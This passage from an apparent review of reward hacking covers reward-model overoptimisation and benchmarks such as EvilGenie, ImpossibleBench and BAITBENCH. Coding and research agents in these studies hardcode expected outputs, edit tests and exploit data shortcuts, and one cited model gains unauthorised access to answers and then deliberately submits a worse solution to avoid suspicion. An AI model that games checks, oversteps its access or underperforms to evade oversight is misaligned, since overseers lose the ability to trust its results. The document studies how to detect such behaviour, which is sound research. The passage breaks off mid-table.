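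Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a regular pattern in language models. A large "gold" reward model played the part of human graders and supplied the training data for smaller proxy reward models. The researchers optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. They measured how far each language model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

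$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where the constants α and β depend on the proxy model's size and training data. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at

$$d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times as far. The proxy score can continue to rise throughout, so it gives no sign that the peak has passed.

In these experiments, larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as wide, and their gold scores peaked at about the same distance. This pattern is milder than the sudden failures that Pan and colleagues saw. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far, while Pan and colleagues did not fix how far larger networks moved during training. Penalising the KL divergence, a common safeguard, did not measurably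 improve the gold score at a given distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in those methods and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, their version explains 97% to 99% of the variation. But fitting these curves requires measuring the gold score. All of these studies also use a model in place of human judgement, so the curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's.

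### Hidden tests and impossible tasks

For programming agents, the usual independent measure is a set of tests the agent never sees. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked how well this works. They gave agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests, but held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. They also had language models read the submitted code, checked for edits to the test files, and reviewed flagged cases by hand.

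Fourteen submissions from three commercial coding agents passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. In seven, the agent cheated, mostly by writing the expected outputs into the program. Three used heuristics that work on many inputs but do not solve the problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. A failed hidden test is therefore a reason to read the code, but it does not prove that the agent cheated.

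The hidden tests also missed some faults. In three cases Anthropic's Claude Code submitted a heuristic that passed every visible and hidden test. Ten tests would be few even if well chosen, because a program wrong on 5% of inputs passes ten random tests 60% of the time. In EvilGenie the hidden tests also came from the same pool as the visible ones. If most cases in the pool have the answer 0, a program that prints 0 for every large input can pass both sets. More tests from that pool would not help much, but tests that someone else wrote from the problem statement might.

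GPT-5, a language model that read the code, did better. On problems with clear specifications, it raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. However, the human reviewers mainly checked submissions that some detector had flagged, so cheating that every detector missed would not be counted. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues report that in another study, model judges did substantially worse on large software projects.

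Nine of the problems had the opposite fault. Their tests accepted only one of several valid outputs, or contradicted the problem statement. The agents cheated much more often on these problems. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers into its program on four of the nine, compared with one of the 145 clear problems. An overly narrow measure can reject a discovery and make an exploit more likely. Gabor and colleagues suggest that an agent which edits such a test to accept every correct answer may be doing something useful, so even a repair can be hard to classify.

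*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests to contradict the task, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. An honest agent would score zero, so any pass is a sign of cheating, and nobody has to interpret the code first. Stronger models generally cheated more.

This method has limits too. Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of the recorded cheats, the agent corrected a wrong test. It had been told not to touch the tests, but in ordinary work a developer might have wanted the correction. Cheating rates measured on one kind of faulty test also don't hold for another. On impossible contest problems, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%, but on the nine ambiguous problems in EvilGenie they cheated 44% and 33% of the time. Gabor and colleagues think models may be more willing to copy a correct answer than a wrong one. They also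 found that cheating doesn't always increase with ability. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less, though they may cheat more on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

### Planted shortcuts in research tasks

Agents now also run machine-learning experiments, where the exploit may be in the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) contains three prediction tasks, each with a known shortcut. The agent repeatedly edits a prediction program and scores it on a public test set. Researchers then score the final program on a hidden test set without the shortcut.

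In the first task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the target value is

$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}$$

The first term depends on the row's 50 features x, and b_e is a fixed offset for entity e that the features cannot predict. Each entity in the public test also appears four times in the training data, so an agent can look up its earlier values and average them. The features account for about 40% of the variance, the offsets for 40% and noise for 20%. An ideal honest model therefore has a typical error of √0.6 = 0.77 standard deviations, while the lookup reduces it to about 0.5. In the second test set every entity is new, so there are no earlier values to look up.

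In the second task, the training data contains hidden near-copies of the public test rows, so an agent can copy their targets. In the third, the labels are coin flips. No honest method can beat 50% accuracy, but an agent that tries enough programs will find one that does well by luck. The best of 20 random guessers gets about 70% right on average with 20 test rows, but less than 51% with 20,000.

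Whether the entity lookup is an exploit depends on what the model is used for. If a company only wants predictions for its existing customers, learning each customer's offset is good practice. It fails when the predictions have to work for new customers, a requirement the basic prompt did not mention. A second prompt ruled out entity overlap, duplicates and other shortcuts, so results under that prompt are better evidence of misbehaviour.

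Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs by seven agents, all built on models that newer ones have since surpassed. The table gives the percentage of runs classed as reward hacking, averaged over the two judges.

| Agent | All runs | Basic prompt | Prompt against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
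| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Overall | 57.1 | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Kimi's low figure is misleading because 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%. The rate also varied by task, from 82.5% for entity overlap and 72.5% for near-copies to 16.3% for coin flips.

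The prompt against shortcuts reduced the overall rate by 6.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate was 56.3% with the labels and 55.6% without them. In a small pilot on another task, just asking the agent to log its experiments had seemed to stop the cheating, which fell from two of three runs to none of three, but the larger study did not reproduce that result.

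The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third from a different model family gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. Each judge agreed less often with people, matching the human label in 19 of 25 cases with clear verdicts. Those cases came mostly from the difficult ones. The judges also saw the scores on the second test set, so their verdicts do not independently confirm what those scores show.

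The size of the drop in score on the second set separates the runs that the judges cleared from those they classed as hacking well. About 70% of the cleared runs also did worse on the second set, so a rule that treated any drop as an exploit would have misclassified most of them. But their median loss of accuracy in the coin-flip task was only half a percentage point, compared with 25 points for the hacking runs.

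Both judges found an exploit in 681 runs. In 404 of these (59.3%), the agent's own text named the shortcut or questioned the method. But in 291 of the 404 the agent presented the shortcut as a successful strategy, and in only 113 did it question whether the method was valid. A judge who waited for the agent to raise a concern would have missed five out of six exploits, while the second test set needed no confession. (What an agent's reasoning can add is a matter for a later section.)

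### A diagnostic that rose with the reward

A supposedly independent measure can fail because it shares a component with the reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on legal questions with yes-or-no answers. The reward depended on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, not on whether the answer was right. For monitoring, they also computed a "Confidence Theater Score" between 0 and 1, meant to measure how lawyerly a response looked regardless of its correctness.

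On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, while the diagnostic score rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The score combined the same three features as the reward, and its scaling made length dominate. By the paper's formula, a response with no citations or jargon scores about 0.90 at 107 words, the average length before training, and about 0.99 at 193 words, the average afterwards. The score therefore had little room to rise, and after training nearly every response scored near the maximum, whether or not it was correct. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be "structurally independent" of the reward it monitors.

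Accuracy, which the reward ignored, gave a clear early warning. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it fell within the first tenth of training:

| Training step (of 476) | Reward | Diagnostic score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.35 | 0.89 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.34 | 0.92 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.09 | 0.94 | 33.3% |

It did not reveal the cause, however. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole loss of accuracy. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, though it gave only about 35 answers. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens (word fragments). Since the reward favoured long responses, the model may have learned to avoid giving an answer, or it may have been cut off before reaching one. A test with a higher limit would distinguish the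 two explanations. Both count as exploits of the reward, but if the model was cut off, asking for the answer first might have prevented much of the loss. The study used only one training run.

A second diagnostic checked whether citations looked genuine, for example whether the parties' names were long enough and the volume numbers were possible. All 12 case names that the researchers extracted after training passed, including five mentions of "Boxx v. Long", but the check could not show whether any of the cases existed. Finding that out requires looking them up in a database, which is slower but measures what a reader of legal advice needs to know.

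### When the measure becomes a target

An independent measure can stop being independent through use, most obviously when designers add it to the reward. Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could train against their anomaly detectors, but warn that the agent would then optimise against the detectors too, so the detectors would have to withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

Hidden tests can also shape behaviour more slowly, through selection. Suppose a team saves ten versions of a policy and keeps the one that does best on 200 hidden tests. If all ten really succeed half the time and their errors are independent, the winner will on average appear about 5 percentage points better than it is, by luck. If one version has found a flaw in the hidden tests, the team will tend to choose it. The tests then affect which behaviour the team keeps, even though no version was trained on them.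 Wahi warns that even an overall score can leak information about the tests if it repeatedly influences such choices.

Comparing both scores during training runs into this problem too, because stopping when the independent measure peaks is also a form of selection. Wahi's remedy is a final set of tests that plays no part in development. The team can use one measure to decide when to stop and which version to keep, then run a second once on the chosen policy. If a disappointing result sends the team back to training, the second measure has also influenced development, and the next candidate needs a new one.

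## Changing the conditions to see whether the strategy survives

A judge can test a strategy by keeping the scoring the same and changing something that has no bearing on the intended outcome, such as the exact friction of a floor or the position of a wall. A strategy that achieves the outcome should keep most of its advantage, while one that depends on an accident of the environment should lose its advantage if the change removes that accident.

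A change can make the task harder for every policy, so the judge should also run a reference policy under both sets of conditions. If J is the return under the original conditions and J′ the return under the new ones, the share of the advantage that survives is

$$\rho=\frac{J'(\pi)-J'(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Suppose a new policy scores 100 and the standard method scores 80, and after the change they score 60 and 40. The new policy has lost 40% of its score but kept its 20-point lead, so ρ = 1. If it had also dropped to 40, ρ would be 0.

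The judge should run the trained policy without further training. Retraining under the new conditions would instead test whether an agent would find the strategy there too.

### Hide-and-seek, stage by stage

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The arena contained walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 steps, the seekers could not move and neither team earned points. At each step after that, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned points for using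 boxes or ramps.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a fort. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to bring a ramp to the fort and climb in. After only another 10 million episodes, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there.

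The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they hid. About 270 million episodes had passed since the previous new strategy, so a long period without new strategies is weak evidence that an environment has no faults left.

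Riding a box, or "box surfing", works because the simulator applies a force directly to an agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grips it therefore carries the box along. A person could not do this, because any push on the box from their hands would come with an opposite push from their feet.

The agents found other faults too. Early versions of the arena had no boundary, and Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The trade site Packt Hub reports that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

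According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted forts but not box surfing. However, surprise does not distinguish the welcome strategies from the faults, since OpenAI writes that it had not known the environment supported some of the six strategies. Reward does not distinguish them either. Hiders earn the same for dragging a ramp away as for pushing it through a wall, because both deprive the seekers of a ramp, but pushing it through a wall depends on an error in the simulated physics. The designers wanted strategies that people might try in such a game, so they could fix the physics without changing anything they cared about. The table gives the results to expect if agents could push off only from the floor or another surface, and if walls stopped every object.

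| Strategy | What it depends on | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Building a fort | Boxes that block sight and movement | Still works |
| Climbing in by a ramp | A slope next to a wall | Still works |
| Locking ramps far away | Locks, which the designers provided | Still works |
| Surfing on a box | A force that needs nothing to push against | Stops |
| Pushing a ramp through a wall | An error in the contact physics | Stops |
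| Locking every box | Locks, and opponents that can surf | Works, but has no purpose |

The last row shows how the test can mislead. Locking every box exploits nothing, but it would lose its advantage after the repair because it was a defence against an exploit. Someone who looked only at that loss would wrongly conclude that the team locking the boxes was the one using an exploit.

A strategy can be unrealistic without being an exploit. Real furniture has no locks that only one team can open, but the designers included these locks on purpose. The defence also did not depend on being able to lock ramps. In a simpler arena where agents could lock boxes but not ramps, newly trained hiders pulled the ramp into their room before blocking the doors.

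The change must also leave in place whatever a sound strategy needs. When Baker and colleagues trained agents without walls, they saw four stages of strategy instead of six, and only two when each team had a single member. Lone hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields. Fewer strategies appeared because the agents had less to work with, so the result is not evidence against forts. Testing the trained policies under new conditions without retraining them was a better check, and they still worked with slightly more hiders, ramps or boxes than in training.

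*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, a 2023 study with flying agents, again produced chasing and fort building. It left out ramps, which are useless to an agent that can fly over a wall. But hiders earned a reward for closing doors and windows, so the result is weak evidence that forts emerge without a reward that encourages them.

A variant of the original game produced a strategy that is harder to classify. Hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers tried three versions of a penalty for hiders that went near the walls, and the hiders learned to trap the seekers in all three, so the strategy did not depend on that penalty. It relied on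 the seekers being unable to move at the start, which was a rule of the game rather than a fault. The strategy protects the food, but it did not produce the large structures the researchers wanted to study.

### Fireballs that existed only in a model

Some researchers train agents in a simulator that is itself a neural network. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom where the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. They trained a network to predict what happens next, then trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions. The agent's score was the number of time steps it stayed alive, up to 2,100.

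In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all during some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. Movement has no such effect in the real game. The network had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that a random player rarely reaches. The agent also received the network's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find movements that led to wrong predictions.

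Ha and Schmidhuber could make the predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained agents at several temperatures and then put each one into the real game.

| Temperature in training | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

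The agent with the highest score in the model survived slightly fewer steps in the real game than a random policy, which survives 210, so its advantage did not carry over. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 beat the previous best score on the public leaderboard, 820 steps. Unpredictable fireballs made the model harder than the game, but they also made the model's errors harder to exploit. More randomness is not always better, since scores fell in both the model and the game at a temperature of 1.30.

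A judge who compared scores inside the model would have picked the worst agent. A hundred episodes in the real game, which was available here, would have revealed the mistake. When trials in the real environment take a lot of time or money, a judge could run the policy in the model at a temperature not used in training. A policy that survives only when the model's predictions are nearly fixed probably depends on errors in those predictions.

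### Battles won by another program

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, set up small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit of one army, and the game's built-in program controls the other. The goal is to win as many battles as possible. By default the agents earn reward for damage, for kills and for winning, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

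The agents that farmed regenerating shields exploited the reward for damage. In an invented example, an enemy has 100 points of health and a shield of 50. Killing it outright earns 150 points for damage, plus the bonuses. Each time the agents let the shield recover and shoot it down again, they earn another 50. Stopping shields from regenerating would expose the strategy, and it would make no difference to an army that kills its enemies promptly. New maps or starting positions would not expose it, because it works wherever shields regenerate. A judge therefore needs some idea of what a strategy might depend on before choosing what to change.

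In other experiments, the researchers did not add rewards for damage or kills. The agents' rewards rose, and training seemed to be going well. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that when the team watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over the units and fought well.

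An independent measure such as the win rate would not have caught this, because the army really did win. Watching the battles exposed it, and rerunning them with units that stop when they leave the area would also expose it. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer step in. Idle StarCraft units also normally fight back when attacked, so the benchmark gives the agents copies of the units with that response switched off. The benchmark was supposed to show what the agents themselves had learned, though a player who only wanted to win might be happy to let a competent program take over.

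### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Testing in the real world removes a simulator's faults, but a strategy may still depend on accidental features of the laboratory. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. An evolutionary algorithm tried designs on a real circuit board, kept the highest-scoring ones and varied them. The target was 25,000 cycles a second, using ten transistors and none of the capacitors that normally set the timing. The score rewarded a strong signal, a steady frequency and closeness to the target. It also rewarded strong signals that were just noise, because otherwise the search never got started.

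Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, using the conductive tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring equipment sampled each signal for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio waves were steady enough for that long. Switching off the computers would have stopped their signals, but should not affect an oscillator. A longer sample or a rerun in another room would also have exposed them.

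The genuine oscillators also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, circuits had stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with, because current had been flowing through it.

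These circuits did produce the required wave, so losing it after an unrelated change shows only that they worked under a narrow range of conditions, not that they had cheated the score. An engineer who needs one circuit on one bench could use such an oscillator, but a manufacturer who has to fit a new transistor in every copy could not. The record that designers write before training should therefore include the conditions that a solution has to tolerate.

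The reverse problem also appeared. Researchers simulated one of the working oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, and the simulated version did not oscillate. Anyone who relied on the simulation would have rejected a working circuit.

### From simulation to a real race

The racing drone Swift is an example of successful transfer. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained its policy in simulation and then raced it against three human champions on a 75-metre lap with seven gates. Swift won 5 of 9 races against one champion, 4 of 7 against another and 6 of 9 against the third. It also set the fastest time of the event, half a second ahead of the best human.

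The races are strong evidence that Swift's skill was real, because a policy that relied on simulator faults would not have got round the course. Swift's 15 wins in 25 races do not prove that it is the better racer, since an equally good pilot would win at least that many about 21% of the time.

Swift unexpectedly took tighter turns than the champions and turned to face the next gate later than they did, even though its reward included a term for keeping that gate in view. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it relied on motion sensors and other visual features in the meantime. Both behaviors carried over to a physical drone.

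They survived partly because the researchers had corrected the simulator first. An early version of the policy flew the real course for about 50 seconds in total. The researchers recorded how the drone's movements and its position estimates differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator and continued training there.

They also ran simulated tests to measure how much this mattered, using more realistic aerodynamics, noisier position estimates or both. They compared Swift with three other controllers: a learned policy without the corrections, a learned policy trained on randomly varied conditions, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. Under ideal conditions all four finished, and the conventional controller was the quickest. Under each of the more realistic conditions, none of the other three could complete a lap, while Swift finished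 every time and was only slightly slower.

Those three controllers were flying through the gates as fast as they could, not exploiting anything. Their strategies failed because the conditions they had been prepared for were too simple. A drop in performance on real hardware therefore doesn't show by itself that a strategy was an exploit. One way to find out is to correct the simulator with a small amount of real data and run the strategy again. If the advantage comes back after a little retraining, the idea was probably sound and the simulator was too crude. If the strategy gains nothing in the corrected simulator, it probably depended on an error in the original one.

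Success in the real world is also limited evidence. Swift had trained on data from this course, where the champions had also practised for a week, and it can fail if the lighting changes the appearance of the gates. It also had no information about its opponent and always flew for the best expected time. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. That risk is tolerable in a race between drones, but the same policy would be unacceptable near people, however well it transferred. The radio circuits' strategy was useless even though it worked in a real room.

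### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained an agent, called an adversary, solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the best-known result, the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring, and KataGo does not detect the danger in time. The adversary could win even when KataGo used 10 million steps of look-ahead search per move.

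These wins pass the exact check just as AlphaGo's do. The researchers wanted to find weaknesses in KataGo, and the adversary exposed a severe one. If they had wanted a strong Go player and used wins against KataGo as the proxy reward, the same policy would be an exploit.

Changing the opponent shows whether the adversary is a strong player, since a strong player should be able to beat many different opponents. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) notes that people can easily deal with the shapes that defeat the programs, so the attack should be of little use against a competent human.

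The same test also applies to KataGo. A program that plays Go well should keep its advantage against an unusual opponent, but KataGo lost its advantage against this one. That doesn't make its ordinary play an exploit, because the strategy is sound but has a weakness that its usual opponents never exposed.

KataGo's developer tried to defend against such attacks by adding positions from them to the program's training. The researchers then trained their adversary further against the updated program. It won 65% of games against the version from December 2023, which used 4,096 steps of search per move. The developer added more positions, but another adversary won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when that version used 65,536 steps. Both win rates were lower than against the undefended program, so the defence made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness.

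Each successful attack came from adapting an older adversary to the new defence. Replaying only the old attack would have made the updated program look safe. To check a later version, a judge would have to train a new adversary against it for long enough to find a different ring.

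## Finding out why the strategy works

A strategy that does well on an independent measure and survives a change of conditions probably works, but neither result explains how. Knowing how it works helps the judge predict where it is likely to fail next. Scores alone cannot provide this explanation, since two policies can earn the same return for different reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to run to the right through a game level instead of going for the coin that earned the reward. Its results looked perfect as long as the coin lay to the right.

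Moving the coin would distinguish between the two explanations. In general, a judge can watch the behaviour, think of several explanations for it, and look for a situation where those explanations predict different behaviour.

### A drone that looks at the gates

Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, trained a racing drone to fly from camera images alone. The policy received a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and set the drone's thrust and rotation, without any measurement of position or speed. It earned 10 points for passing a gate and lost 4 for a collision. At every other step its reward was

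$$r_k=(d_{k-1}-d_k)-0.01\,\lVert\omega_k\rVert$$

where d is the distance to the centre of the next gate and ω is the drone's rate of rotation. Swift, the drone that raced human champions, had a reward term for keeping the next gate in view. This drone had none, and the formula even charged it slightly for rotating. It still kept its camera on the next gate.

Romero and colleagues suspected that the drone looks at gates to work out where it is, since the background blurs at such a low resolution. But a drone also tends to face the gate it is flying towards, so the camera's direction could be a side effect. To find out, they trained another policy on a figure-of-eight track with two extra gates beside it. The drone did not have to fly through the extra gates and earned no reward for doing so.

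The new policy divided its view more evenly between the real gates and the extra ones. If it looked at gates only as a side effect of flying forwards, its view would not have changed in this way. However, the policy may turn towards anything that looks like a gate, because gates usually come with reward. Replacing the extra gates with patterned posters would test that.

| Why the camera turns | With extra gates | With posters |
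|---|---|---|
| The drone faces the way it flies | No change | No change |
| It uses landmarks to find its position | Looks at them too | Looks at them too |
| It turns towards anything gate-shaped | Looks at them too | No change |

The evidence is a set of plots of the camera's direction, which show which way the behaviour changed but not by how much. If the landmark explanation is right, the drone is most likely to get lost where something hides the gates. The team also flew a real drone at up to 9 metres per second, and the camera behaviour carried over. However, the drone navigated using computer-rendered images, so the flight tested the policy on real aerodynamics but not on real camera images. A flight with a real camera would test the explanation better, because the explanation concerns what the drone sees.

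### A result that broke its author's limit

In Dharna and colleagues' collection, the physicist Mario Krenn describes a program he wrote in 2014 to search for new experiments in quantum optics. The program assembled virtual set-ups at random from the lasers, beam splitters and other parts in his laboratory, and calculated the quantum state each would produce. It kept useful set-ups as building blocks for later ones.

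Krenn wanted photons with complex entanglement, a quantum link that makes measurements on separate particles agree. In his colour analogy, a pair whose photons are both red or both green has two-dimensional entanglement, and adding blue as a third option makes it three-dimensional. He allowed the program two crystals, each able to emit a three-dimensional pair, and assumed that the limit was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, the program had found a state with 10 dimensions.

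Either the simulator was wrong, as it was when the hide-and-seek agents surfed on boxes, or the limit was wrong. Krenn discussed the set-up for several days with Anton Zeilinger, his doctoral supervisor, and found that the limit was wrong. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, either the first crystal produces all four photons or the second does, and the two possibilities are in a quantum superposition. The photons' paths overlap, so the photons appear to have passed through both crystals. Their crystal of origin then becomes another property that can contribute to the entanglement.

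Leonard Mandel had demonstrated the underlying technique in a famous experiment in the early 1990s. Krenn had not known of it, and nobody had applied it to this kind of entanglement. His experiment was better evidence than rerunning the simulator, because it had shown, independently of the program, that the step that looked impossible worked in a laboratory.

The explanation then led to results that the program had not produced. Krenn's group worked out many further cases by hand. They also noticed that the number of ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs was 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. Graph theorists already knew this sequence as the number of ways to divide all the matches between 2, 4, 6 or 8 teams into rounds in which every team plays once. Physicists can now translate questions about experiments into questions about graphs. Several groups have also observed some of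 the predicted effects in the laboratory, and a fault in the simulator would have been very unlikely to lead to predictions that came true.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Krenn could examine his solution part by part, as mathematicians could with FunSearch's programs, but the computation behind a neural network's chess move is spread over thousands of numbers. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the network that people do not have and tested whether top players could learn them.

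They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which is the list of numbers it computes for a position. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. Let z⁺ be the activity along the continuation it chose and z⁻ the activity along a worse one. The method looks for the vector v that solves

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ at every step } t$$

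The condition picks out something that AlphaZero's preferred line has more of than the worse one. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in v sets most of them to zero, which makes v more likely to capture one idea than a mixture. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so the program has to exclude it.)

A vector in a network's activity can correlate with a plan without causing it. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* tested for causation using known strategic themes. AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a theme when its network's activity was pushed along the vector for that theme, so the vector did influence its moves.

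The researchers kept only the candidate concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which studied example positions and then had to find the stronger version's move in new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's games could, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

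Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took the test. Each first chose moves in positions that illustrated three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same positions, without any name or description of the concepts, and finally chose moves in new positions. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
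|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. If studying the analysis made no difference, 8 or more of the 10 concepts that changed would improve by chance about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, so this mix of results with an average of 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The study also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players at this level already do.

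In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on a more aggressive square, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance justifies the apparently wasted time because it exposes Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. With the pawn on its original square, the same sacrifice loses. The player who saw this puzzle found none of AlphaZero's four moves for the concept before studying the analysis, and two afterwards.

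The study is good evidence that some of AlphaZero's surprising moves follow patterns that people can apply in new positions. It does not show that anyone can put the patterns into words, and Schut and colleagues say that their own descriptions may be incomplete. The study also does not help rule out an exploit, because people can learn exploits too, as a Go expert did with the cyclic attack on KataGo. AlphaZero's ideas count as discoveries because they win games under the full rules of chess.

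### What an agent writes and what it does

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning as they work, and the software around them logs every command. Both records can reveal causes that can't be seen from the score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos model. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Nobody would have suspected this from the score alone. A log can show that a model opened the answers, but in this case only the reasoning explained why the solution was imperfect.

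*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) compared how well detectors work with and without the agents' reasoning. It used Terminal-Wrench, a collection of runs in which agents worked at a command line. The hacking runs came from agents instructed to cheat. In one version of these runs, a language model had rewritten the agents' messages to remove open references to hacking. Another version contained only the commands and their output. The table gives the percentage of hacks each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs.

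| Detector | With reasoning | Actions only |
|---|---|---|
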